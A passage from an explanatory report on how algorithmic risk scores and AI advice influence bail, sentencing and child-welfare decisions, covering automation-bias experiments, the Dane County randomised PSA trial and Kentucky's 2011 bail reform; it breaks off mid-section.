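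The average influence was 0.61, so people gave the score more weight than their own judgment. This often meant lowering their estimates. The score differed from the average unaided estimate by an average of 25 points when it was lower and 11 points when it was higher.

When the score was higher than participants' own estimates, it had more influence for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). When the score was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups. Participants who saw the score also estimated a risk above it for 30 percent of Black defendants and 22 percent of white defendants.

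Some of this difference seems to come from counting the same record twice. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, even though the score already included these. Black defendants had more of them on average. New Jersey's old rule let the judge count Amed Ingram's record twice in much the same way. Once Green and Chen accounted for such facts, race no longer predicted who got an estimate above the score, but it still predicted how strongly a high score raised participants' estimates.

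Participants would have done better by relying on the score more. Without it, they put the risk at 50 percent or more for 17.7 percent of the defendants who later stayed out of trouble. That share fell to 14.8 percent when they saw the score, and was 10.1 percent for the score alone. The few people who said they had followed the score completely were the most accurate. But participants, unlike a judge with a hospital letter, had almost no information that the tool lacked, so they had little chance of catching its mistakes.

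### Answering before seeing the advice

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. For each defendant, they answered once, saw a computer program's prediction with a note that it was right 68 percent of the time, and then answered again.

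Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6 percent) after seeing the program's advice, 340 to match it and 50 to move away from it. Their agreement with the program rose from 71.7 percent to 77.3 percent. Most of the final agreement therefore existed before they saw the advice, which a study that recorded only final answers could not have shown.

The 7.6 percent figure also understates the advice's influence, because most participants already agreed with it and had no reason to change. Participants switched 23 percent of the 1,458 answers that first differed from the advice.

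Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime. Participants changed 8.45 percent of their answers after that advice, against 5.7 percent after advice that predicted a new crime. But they had also disagreed with predictions of no new crime far more often, so they had more answers to change. Disagreements fell by 18 percent (from 1,149 to 939) when the advice predicted no new crime and by 26 percent (from 309 to 229) when it predicted one. By this measure, the harsher advice was slightly more persuasive. The experiment therefore weakly supports the idea that people follow advice mainly when it favours release.

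Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the effects in both experiments as modest. That description fits the second experiment better than the first, but the two results are compatible. Suppose someone thinks a defendant has an 80 percent chance of reoffending and the score is 40 percent. With an influence of 0.61, the person's estimate drops sharply, to about 56 percent. If asked only whether the defendant would reoffend, the same person would answer "yes" both times. People may also be reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

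### Experiments with real judges

Real judges took part in two experiments on sentencing, where a risk score has a different legal role than it does at bail. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, asked 340 judges to sentence a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions of the case, in which the man was either fairly poor or fairly well off and the file either included or omitted risk information.

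Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the estimated chances that a judge would send him to jail or prison:

| | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Better-off defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The average chance of incarceration for the two defendants is about 53 percent with or without the risk information. Looking only at that average would miss the effect of the information, which moved the two men's chances by about 15 points in opposite directions. Skeem and her co-authors think that judges treated poverty as a partial excuse unless the file drew their attention to risk, in which case they treated it as a sign of future crime. They deliberately chose a borderline case and warn that the effect is probably smaller in real courtrooms.

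The other experiment, *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments* (Jonnson and Viljoen, 2020), gave 139 judges a case about a teenager who had admitted theft. Every version described his circumstances, with either few or several risk factors, and some added a rating from a risk tool. This comes close to testing whether a score influences judges beyond the facts behind it. The rating did not significantly change where judges wanted to place him, but it led them to recommend more intensive programmes for the high-risk version and to agree more with each other about those programmes.

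Each group had only 28 to 45 judges, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on placement. Fewer than 7 percent of the judges Jonnson and Viljoen invited gave usable answers, and those who did may have been unusually interested in risk tools.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of real sentencing in Maryland that used errors people had made in calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. This is some evidence that judges over-rely on recommendations, and in those cases the over-reliance helped the defendant.

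### Judges and language models

Newer experiments test advice from large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Few judges depend on these tools yet. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 5.4 percent of the US federal judges surveyed used AI tools daily and 38.4 percent never used them.

The most useful experiment for the question about hearings concerns unpaid debts. When a defendant does not answer a lawsuit, the court can give the creditor a default judgment, but staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students to do these checks on real files from Los Angeles, which averaged about 55 pages. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for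 each. Half had a language model's recommendation on every requirement, with quotations from the file and links to the pages they came from.

Students with the assistant were right about 5 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 26 percent less time. They followed some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. So people can spend less time on a file and still review it better if the advice makes the evidence quicker to find. A bail score doesn't make evidence quicker to find, because it gives the judge a number rather than a passage to read.

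The same study shows that people can miss problems without any advice. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. Court attorneys there spend about four minutes on a case.

In a much larger experiment in Pakistan, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive a legal chatbot with training on how to use it, the chatbot with general training, or general training alone. They estimate that in a district with a typical share of judges in the first group, courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly. Judges used the chatbot mainly for legal research and writing, and the chatbot training steered them away from asking it open-ended legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to spot.

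The judges did not report spending more time on research or administration, so something else must explain the extra cases. They may have written faster or heard less evidence in each case. Appeal rates and the quality of written opinions don't show which.

### Time pressure, accountability and other causes

Most evidence about time pressure comes from outside the courts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance on automation to limited attention, and said people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. A bail judge with a full calendar fits that description, but the review does not establish how large the effect would be in court, where two lawyers also compete for the judge's attention.

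Accountability is harder to apply to judges. Having to answer to others seems to reduce automation bias, but that probably depends on what people have to answer for. In a further experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid people according to different rules, with 20 participants under each:

| Payment rule | Effect on how often people changed their answer after advice |
|---|---|
| Equal reward for right answers and penalty for wrong ones | None detected |
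| Larger penalty for wrongly predicting a crime | None detected |
| Larger penalty for failing to predict a crime | None detected |
| Small sure reward for following the advice, and a penalty for departing from it and being wrong | Roughly doubled |

The last rule comes close to the protection from blame that critics think a score gives judges. Someone who followed bad advice still earned 10 pence, while someone who rejected good advice lost 20 or 50 pence, depending on the version. The larger penalty for missing a crime made people predict more crime, but it did so before they saw any advice. These results suggest that fear of releasing someone who commits a crime makes people harsher in general, and that they rely on the score only if following it protects them. The groups were small and the stakes were pennies, so the results are little more than a reason to test the idea on judges.

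### What reduces over-reliance

One remedy for over-reliance on automated advice is to make people decide before they see it. Psychologists call steps like this cognitive forcing functions, and *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) cites research showing that they can reduce over-reliance. In the paper's own experiment, people made better decisions when they saw advice only where it was likely to help than when they saw it every time.

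A court could adopt the first idea by having the judge hear both lawyers and write down a provisional decision before seeing the risk score. This would protect the decision more than it would protect the hearing, because a judge who knows a score is coming might still cut the lawyers short, expecting to use the score to settle any doubt.

Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and others in which explanations that let people check the evidence made them less likely to accept it. These results suggest that a bail report listing each missed court date with its case number would be more useful than a paragraph about why the defendant is high risk, because a defence lawyer can look up a case number.

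Seeing a tool's mistakes may do little to change how much people rely on it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told another group after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. These participants changed their answers about as often as people who never found out, even when the researchers arranged the early cases so that the program was mostly wrong. Bail judges get much slower and less complete feedback.

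### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence on how people respond to wrong scores comes from a real workplace rather than a laboratory. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases were labeled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate them. A software fault fed wrong information into the scoring tool, often by recording a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been.

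Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated 58 percent of the cases that deserved the mandatory label before they had the tool, and 71 percent afterwards. But they often departed from it when it was wrong. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families also opened cases far more often where the score had been too low, which suggests that the hotline staff were right.

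Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that displayed the mandatory label, and still investigated 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake. There was little sign that they corrected for lower scores that were too high. If bail judges behaved in the same way, they would notice a falsely low score for a dangerous defendant more often than a falsely high score for a harmless one.

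De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff could correct the scores because they heard the call themselves, could search the county's records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Few bail judges have all three advantages. The staff also had correct records to search, because the fault was in the software. When a PSA score is wrong because the criminal record is wrong, the judge may be looking at the same mistaken record, and the defence lawyer may be the only person in the room who can point out the error.

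Hotline staff needed permission to depart from the mandatory label and still did so in about a third of cases, so extra work does not always stop people from disagreeing with a recommendation. New Jersey also adds work, by requiring judges to explain a release that goes against the recommendation.

### What laboratory participants could not do

Most participants in the bail experiments were not judges, and no participant's answer sent anyone to jail. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend the choice of participants by arguing that judges bring different habits from different courts, but random assignment would spread those differences across the groups. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) adds that participants recruited online only make predictions, unlike experts, who make decisions.

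Law students may not be good substitutes for judges either. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compares how 31 federal judges and a group of students had decided the same invented war-crimes appeal. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant swayed the judges, while the students mostly followed precedent. In a later experiment described in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), judges again paid little attention to the law, but sympathy did not sway them. So it is hard to guess whether judges would follow a risk score more or less than students would.

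Participants in the bail experiments received every case as a finished summary, which is the most serious limit on what the experiments can show about hearings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that laboratory participants receive a few consistent and relevant facts, while judges face police reports, victims' statements and other unsorted material. The participants had no witnesses to call or documents to request, so even someone who relied entirely on the score could not have skipped any evidence.

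### An experiment that would measure the hearing

A better experiment would have judges decide how much evidence to hear. Researchers could recruit 200 bail judges and give each of them 12 invented cases on a computer. Each case would open with the charge and a summary of the defendant's record. The judge could then rule at once, or first open the police affidavit, read letters from the defence, watch a recorded witness or ask the arresting officer one of several prepared questions. Each of these steps would use up session time, as it does in court.

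Half the judges would see PSA scores and a recommendation, and the other half would see only the nine facts behind them. Within each half, some would have four minutes per case and others twelve. Three of the cases would include an item that contradicts the score, which judges would find only if they looked. The item might be a threat against a former girlfriend in a case with a low score, or a hospital letter in a case with a high one.

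The experiment would mainly measure which items judges opened, and would record their rulings separately. Suppose that a score reduces the number of items judges open from five to four when they have plenty of time, and from three to one when they are hurried. Critics of the scores predict this larger drop under time pressure. If judges opened fewer items for defendants with low scores and more for everyone else, that would support the claim that scores free time for hard cases. An experiment that recorded only rulings could miss both patterns.

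*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) warns that the share of cases that come with a recommendation can change how judges respond to a recommendation, so every judge in the score group should see a score in all 12 cases. The debt-collection study already had a countdown timer, linked files and a record of the time students spent on each requirement, so the software would need little besides a log of which items each judge opened. Judges who know researchers are watching would probably open more items than they do in court, but that should apply whether or not they see a score.

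## The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

Dane County, which includes Madison, the state capital, randomly chose which bail files contained a PSA report. This addressed the limits of interviews, which could not show what a hurried judge would have done without a score, and of laboratory studies, which involved no real defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases. The county was also speeding up first appearances and introducing text-message reminders, but those changes applied to both groups of defendants, so they can't explain a difference between them.

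### Even and odd case numbers

The trial ran for 30 months, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It covered people who were still in jail at their first appearance. It excluded people whom police had released with a citation and people charged with misdemeanors who had already paid the amount on the state's bail schedule. About 70 percent of the remaining cases included a felony charge.

Each case went through the same steps:

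1. A clerk gave the case the next number in sequence.
2. Court employees looked up the defendant's record and calculated the PSA scores.
3. If the case number was even, they printed a report with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them, and gave copies to the official deciding bail and both lawyers. If the number was odd, the software blocked printing.
4. The official heard from the lawyers and decided on bail.

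*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the interim report on the trial from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab, explains why the researchers used case numbers. Everyone in the courtroom knew the number and could notice a missing report, and nobody could see a way to manipulate the number. The two groups were very similar in age, race, sex, charges and scores.

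Court commissioners hold first appearances in Dane County, and judges take over afterwards. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, held the vast majority of the hearings in the trial, so the results mostly reflect how he used the PSA. At least two commissioners took part, since a reporter watched another, Brian Asmus, decide a case with a PSA report in May 2018, although some accounts say that only one judge did.

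The commissioner had two main options, a signature bond or a cash bond. A signature bond releases the defendant on a signed promise, and he owes money only if he breaks it. A cash bond keeps him in jail until he deposits the amount. The researchers also divided cash bonds into small and large, with $1,000 as the dividing line.

Wisconsin law allowed detention without bail, but local officials considered the procedure too burdensome to use, and Greiner and colleagues found no case in which anyone had tried it. Neither group in the trial therefore had detention hearings that a score could replace. The trial can show how a commissioner used a score at first appearance, but not whether scores lead courts to skip the hearing at which the prosecution must prove that detention is necessary.

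The researchers tracked missed court dates, new arrests, new violent arrests and days in jail. The interim report covers 2,262 cases from the first year, half with the PSA report and half without. Imai and colleagues kept only each person's first case, which left 1,891 cases, 948 with the PSA report and 943 without.

### How the commissioner used the report

Hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes. The commissioner reread the charges and the police affidavit on a computer, and then the prosecutor and the public defender spoke. The prosecutor usually talked about the charges and the defendant's criminal record, and the defender about the defendant's home, family and job. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner normally ordered one.

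Hanson often encouraged the lawyers to refer to the PSA report, and if a prosecutor asked for something different from its recommendation, he asked why. He usually mentioned the report when he announced a decision, and a court employee reminded him if he forgot. The lawyers had little chance to prepare because they received the report only minutes before the session began.

Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missed court dates and the record behind it, then at whether the defendant had another case pending, and then at the score for new arrests. He paid little attention to the violence flag. He gave the recommendation less weight than the scores because he doubted that the county's decision matrix rested on evidence. But he liked the PSA, calling it "the best tool I have". When asked, he said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed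 court dates, new arrests or time in jail.

### Decisions that moved in both directions

The report barely changed the share of people who got a signature bond. In Imai and colleagues' data, 705 people in each group received one, which was about 75 percent of the group without the report and 74 percent of the group with it.

The overall figure hides changes at particular scores. The interim report gives the percentage of cases that ended in a signature bond at each score for new arrests:

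| Score for new arrest | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 45.5% |
| 6 | 41.3% | 25.0% |

When the file included the report, defendants with low scores were more likely to be released without paying, and those with high scores were less likely to be. The differences at scores 2 to 6 were statistically significant. The commissioner therefore did not ignore the scores, although the two changes roughly cancelled out overall.

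The time-saving argument predicts this two-way pattern. The pattern is only weak evidence against the argument about quick guilty pleas, because the commissioner did not try the cases and had little to gain from a plea.

The interim report also found that bail amounts varied about half as much when the commissioner had the PSA report. Greiner and colleagues call this effect strong, but it could depend on a few cases, because most defendants had a bail amount of zero and the highest amount was $1 million. Two extra bails of $1 million in the group without the PSA report would be enough to produce the whole difference.

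Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that having the recommendation modestly increased the commissioner's agreement with it. Without it, his decisions differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. With it, he agreed 5.6 percentage points more often. So the 70 percent agreement rate mostly reflects decisions he would have made anyway, and providing the report removed, on net, about one disagreement in five. That is close to the 23 percent of disagreements in which online participants switched to a program's prediction. When the commissioner's decision and the recommendation differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

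Imai and colleagues also saw signs that the report affected men and women differently. Without the report, 79 percent of women and 74 percent of men received a signature bond. With it, 84 percent of women and 72 percent of men did. They call this evidence suggestive, and the women's figures come from only 400 cases. Neither they nor Greiner and colleagues found a clear effect on racial differences.

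### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

To judge whether the report improved decisions, the researchers had to define a mistake. With new arrests as the outcome, the commissioner can make two kinds. He makes a wrong release if he gives a signature bond to someone whom police later arrest again. He imposes a needless cash bond if he demands cash from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond.

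Court records can show that a release was a mistake but not that a cash bond was unnecessary, because nobody knows how a person who received a cash bond would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every study of bail decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues get around it with simple arithmetic. Everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond either gets one, which is a correct release, or gets a needless cash bond. So in each group

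*needless cash bonds* + *correct releases* = *people who would stay out of trouble*

Because the groups were formed at random, both should have about the same total of correct releases and needless cash bonds per 1,000 cases. If one group has seven more correct releases per 1,000 cases, it should have about seven fewer needless cash bonds. The researchers can therefore estimate how much the report changed the number of needless cash bonds without knowing the number itself.

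Imai and colleagues' counts, converted to cases per 1,000, show how this works:

| | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest (wrong release) | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest (correct release) | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bond | 252 | 256 |

With the report there were 11 fewer wrong releases and 7 more correct ones, which implies 7 fewer needless cash bonds. That is fewer than 20 mistakes avoided per 1,000 cases, which could easily be due to chance. In a simple comparison of two groups this size, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the difference were more than about 70 per 1,000.

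Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for the defendants' records. They found no significant change in wrong releases, needless cash bonds or the two combined. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the simple comparison is a reason for caution about small benefits or harms. The interim report found no significant effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail, but could not rule out a change of 3.5 percentage points in missed court dates or a reduction of ten days in the average time in jail.

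The definition of a mistake is also narrow. A cash bond counts as correct for anyone police would have rearrested after release on a signature bond, even if he pays the cash, goes home and police rearrest him anyway.

### The recommendation on its own

No defendant in the trial had his bail set by the tool's recommendation alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could not compare the commissioner with the tool directly. They know what the tool recommended in every case, but they can compare the two only where the commissioner decided differently, and those cases give a range of possible answers.

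Suppose the recommendation and the commissioner's decision differ in 28 of 100 cases. In 20 of these, the recommendation is cash bond but the commissioner gives a signature bond. Police later arrest 6 of these 20 defendants but not the other 14. Following the recommendation in these 20 cases would have avoided 6 wrong releases and added 14 needless cash bonds.

In the other 8 cases, the recommendation is a signature bond but the commissioner demands cash, so nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond. If all 8 would have stayed out of trouble, following the recommendation would have avoided 8 needless cash bonds. If police would have arrested all 8, following it would have added 8 wrong releases.

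| If the court had followed the recommendation | All 8 would have stayed out of trouble | Police would have arrested all 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in needless cash bonds | +6 | +14 |
| Change in wrong releases | −6 | +2 |
| Change in total mistakes | 0 | +16 |

The tool produces more needless cash bonds than the commissioner, whatever the 8 would have done. It could produce more or fewer wrong releases.

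In the trial, following the PSA's recommendation alone would have produced substantially more needless cash bonds than the commissioner's decisions, while the difference in wrong releases was generally not significant. For non-white defendants, the tool also made significantly more mistakes in total. If a needless cash bond counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release, the commissioner clearly did better overall. At lower weights the comparison was inconclusive, and no weight the researchers tried favoured the tool. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and it too was harsher than the commissioner.

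These results are evidence against requiring judges to follow a recommendation like Dane County's. They are less relevant to Slobogin's proposal, which would let courts detain mainly people whom a validated tool rates as high risk. The comparison tested the local matrix, not the scores, and a more lenient matrix could produce fewer cash bonds from the same scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which showing judges the report would help. Under their best rule, judges would see it only for defendants with fairly high scores on both scales and a violence flag. This would lower the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the report.

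### A close call

WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) describes a hearing for Eddie Armstrong, 27, who came before Commissioner Asmus on May 25, 2018, after 11 days in the Dane County Jail. Armstrong had three pending misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date. One case was over a fight in which he allegedly punched his fiancée and took her phone when she called 911.

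A law intern for the prosecution asked for a $300 cash bond. Armstrong's lawyer thought Armstrong probably could not have paid it. The public defender at the hearing asked for a second chance on a signature bond. Armstrong scored 4 for failure to appear and 3 for new arrest, with no violence flag, and the recommendation was a signature bond without conditions. Asmus said, "Well, I think it's a close call," and ordered a signature bond to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

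Asmus heard both sides before he turned to the tool, so the recommendation did not replace the argument. But it helped settle the case when he could have asked for more information, such as whether the fiancée was afraid of Armstrong. Another five minutes of evidence would be most likely to change the decision in a close case. It is unclear from the report of the hearing whether Asmus would have asked for more without the recommendation.

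An average can completely hide the use of the PSA as a tie-breaker. Suppose that 11 of every 100 cases are close calls and that, without a recommendation, the commissioner is equally likely to choose cash bail or a signature bond in each. He would agree with the tool in five or six of them. If he follows the recommendation in all 11, agreement across the 100 cases rises by about 5.5 percentage points, almost exactly what Ben-Michael and colleagues observed. If the tool recommends cash bail in about half of the close cases, the overall number of signature bonds hardly changes. The same figures could come from a small influence on many cases, so they don't prove that the commissioners used the PSA mainly as a tie-breaker.

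Armstrong came to court two months later with no new charges. In October he missed a morning sentencing hearing because he thought it was in the afternoon. When he turned up later that day, the court cancelled the warrant it had planned. The randomised trial counted an absence only if the court issued a warrant, so this one would probably not have counted.

### Decisions without hearings in the data

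The interim dataset has 45 columns, covering the defendant's age, race and sex, the charges, the PSA's inputs and scores, the bail decision and conditions, and what happened afterwards. Greiner and colleagues list no columns for the length of the hearing, the lawyers' arguments, the commissioner's questions or whether anyone presented evidence. Their account of the hearings comes from interviews and from watching five sessions, some of them before the randomised trial began.

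The trial therefore doesn't show whether the report shortened hearings. The results would be the same if the commissioner had spent five minutes on each odd-numbered case and three on each even-numbered one, as long as the decisions didn't change. They would also be the same if the report had made hearings longer, which is possible because Hanson used it to question prosecutors.

The changes at high and low scores don't settle the matter either. The report sometimes contained facts that the prosecutor had missed, such as a pending case, and a commissioner who changed his mind because of them was using more evidence. But he could also have changed his mind because of the score at the top of the page. The trial compared the whole report with no report, so it cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of a more complete criminal record.

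The hearings would have been easy to measure. The clerk usually announced the case number, and members of the public could watch through a window and hear the courtroom audio. An observer could have timed each hearing and sorted the hearings by whether the case number was even or odd. If hearing lengths typically vary by about two minutes, about 500 hearings would be enough to detect a difference of 30 seconds. At 30 hearings a day, that would take less than four weeks. The observer could also have noted how often the commissioner asked a question and whether the defender got to mention the defendant's job.

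But even a careful count could have shown only a small drop, because the report had little evidence to displace. Hearings took three to seven minutes per person, and almost everything came from lawyers' statements and police paperwork. A trial in a court that regularly holds long detention hearings would test the critics' worry much better.

### Seeing a score in only half the cases

The commissioner handled cases both with and without the report, so seeing it in some cases may have affected his decisions in others. Hanson said that as he got used to the PSA, he became better at guessing the results for defendants whose files had no report. If he acted on those guesses, the two groups of cases became more alike and the trial understated the PSA's effect. Imai and colleagues used only each person's first case, so the commissioner could not have remembered a report from that person's earlier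 case in the trial. But he could still have applied the PSA's general logic to new defendants.

Raji and Liu (2025) make a broader criticism in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, arguing that a judge's willingness to follow a score may depend on how often the judge sees one. A judge who gets scores in only half of cases may largely ignore them to treat everyone consistently, but might come to rely on them if every file had one.

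In their simplest model, the chance that a judge follows a recommendation he disagrees with is

*J* = *b* + *a* × *s*

where *s* is the share of past cases that came with a recommendation, *b* is the judge's starting willingness to follow it, and *a* is how much exposure adds. If *b* is 10 percent and *a* is 20 percent, the judge follows 20 percent of such recommendations when half the files have one and 30 percent when all of them do. A trial like Dane County's would measure the first figure, although a county that adopts the PSA for everyone needs to know the second.

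A trial that shows warnings in half the cases could also overstate the effect of showing them in all. Judges may stop responding if they see too many high-risk warnings, or if they see the tool make mistakes.

Imai and colleagues tested whether the report in one case affected decisions in later ones and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu respond that the test could not have detected the problem they describe. It reshuffled the order of cases with and without reports but kept the share of cases with reports at about half, and in their model the problem depends on that share.

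Raji and Liu also ran simulations with the Dane County data, in which changing how often each simulated judge saw a score changed the measured effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulations assume that judges behave according to the model, so they show only how large the error could be. The criticism still identifies a real gap, because the Dane County trial never varied the share of cases in which a judge saw a score. Raji and Liu propose randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see scores and others never do. Dane County could not have done that, because one commissioner held almost all the hearings.

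The comparison of mistakes has another weakness. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the report can affect a defendant's behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash. But the commissioner usually mentioned the report in front of the defendant, and he rarely specified how closely the county should supervise someone he released. When he referred someone to supervision, the county's pretrial office used the level on the report if there was one, and its own judgment if there was not. The report could therefore have led to different supervision for two people with the same bond, and that could have changed whether they missed court or got arrested again. This weakness does not affect the comparison of the commissioner's decisions.

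### The full data and the sister trials

Dane County expanded its use of the PSA before the trial's results were available. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo dated December 20, 2019, announced that the county would print the report for all eligible defendants from January 3, 2020. This ended the random comparison and raised the share of files with a report from half to all. Raji and Liu's simplest model predicts that the commissioners would then have followed the PSA more often when they disagreed with it, and researchers could use the county's records to check this.

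The lab's final report on the trial followed four years later. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarised it for the county in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The detailed figures on agreement and accuracy come from earlier data. In 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues still used interim data covering about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and they presented their results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

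The same lab has set up other trials of the PSA. Polk and Linn counties in Iowa began using the tool in 2018, with two years of randomisation and two more years of follow-up planned. Greiner and colleagues mention three trials in another state that randomise by person, using odd and even identification numbers. Someone who is arrested repeatedly stays in the same group, so a judge deciding a case without a report cannot draw on one from that person's earlier case. If each judge still sees reports for about half of all defendants, Raji and Liu's objection applies to those trials too.

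## Court data from before and after scores were introduced

Dane County chose at random which bail files contained a risk report, but few other courts have done this. Elsewhere, researchers use ordinary case records to compare decisions made before and after a rule change, or decisions about people whose scores differ by a single point. Courts in Kentucky have scored defendants since 1976, according to a summary of some of this research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Kentucky's records are especially useful because a law added a recommendation to the scores decades later, in 2011, so researchers can study the effect of a recommendation separately from the effect of a score alone.

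### Bail by telephone

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky judges often made first bail decisions by phone in 2011. After police booked someone into jail, a pretrial services officer, who worked for the courts, interviewed the defendant and calculated a score. Within 24 hours, the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. Courts followed this process both before and after the new law, so at this stage there was no evidentiary hearing for a recommendation to replace.

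Officers scored defendants using a checklist, adding points for things such as a missed court date, a pending case or a serious felony charge. They also asked about the defendant's local address and means of support. A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the number of points.

House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade in which Kentucky's jails and prisons had filled up. The law made it mandatory, instead of optional, for officers to report the risk level during the phone call. It also recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

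About 90 percent of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but before the law, judges had released only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching judges' existing practice would have recommended release for scores below 4. Legislators set the cutoff at 14 instead, though neither cutoff was statistically necessary.

A later case suggests that a quick decision can miss evidence of where a defendant lives. The Intercept (2020) interviewed Demontez Campbell, whom police in Hardin County had arrested two years earlier for a burglary that he says was a domestic dispute at his own house. He had a record of nonviolent theft and drug charges. He lived in the house but came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away, and the authorities took the mismatch as a sign that he might flee. Kentucky had switched to the PSA by then, which gives no points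 for an address. A lease or a neighbour could have confirmed at a hearing where he lived.

Kentucky also releases some defendants without a hearing or a judge's decision. Under its administrative release programme, a pretrial officer can release defendants whose scores are low enough, mainly those charged with non-violent misdemeanors. The programme bypasses the judge and the hearing only for people it releases. Robinson, Sassaman and Stevenson recommended this automatic release to judges as a way of saving time for harder cases.

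### A change that wore off

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to study what happened before and after the 2011 law. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also rose while more defendants were out of jail. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for trends that differed across the state.

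Bail practice can change a lot while releases rise only a little, because dropping a money requirement frees only the people who would not have paid. Suppose judges stop requiring money from 15 of every 100 defendants, and 10 of those 15 would have paid anyway. The change then keeps only 5 more people out of jail.

Slobogin predicted that judges who are free to ignore a tool will drift back towards detention. The fading fits that prediction much better than it fits the expectation that judges will rely on a score more heavily as they get used to it. But it doesn't show that judges drifted back because they were hearing more evidence. A judge can return to an old habit, such as setting bail by the charge, as quickly as follow a recommendation.

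Comparing the state before and after House Bill 463 does not isolate the effect of risk scores. The law had about 110 sections, and under one of them, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which changed who was in jail waiting for a decision. The law also introduced the recommendation and made the risk level compulsory on the same day, so the overall change cannot be attributed to either one.

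### Thirteen points and fourteen

Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. The data covered about 131,000 first bail decisions by district judges between March 2011 and June 2013, a period in which the checklist did not change. Albright excluded offences for which police were now supposed to issue citations.

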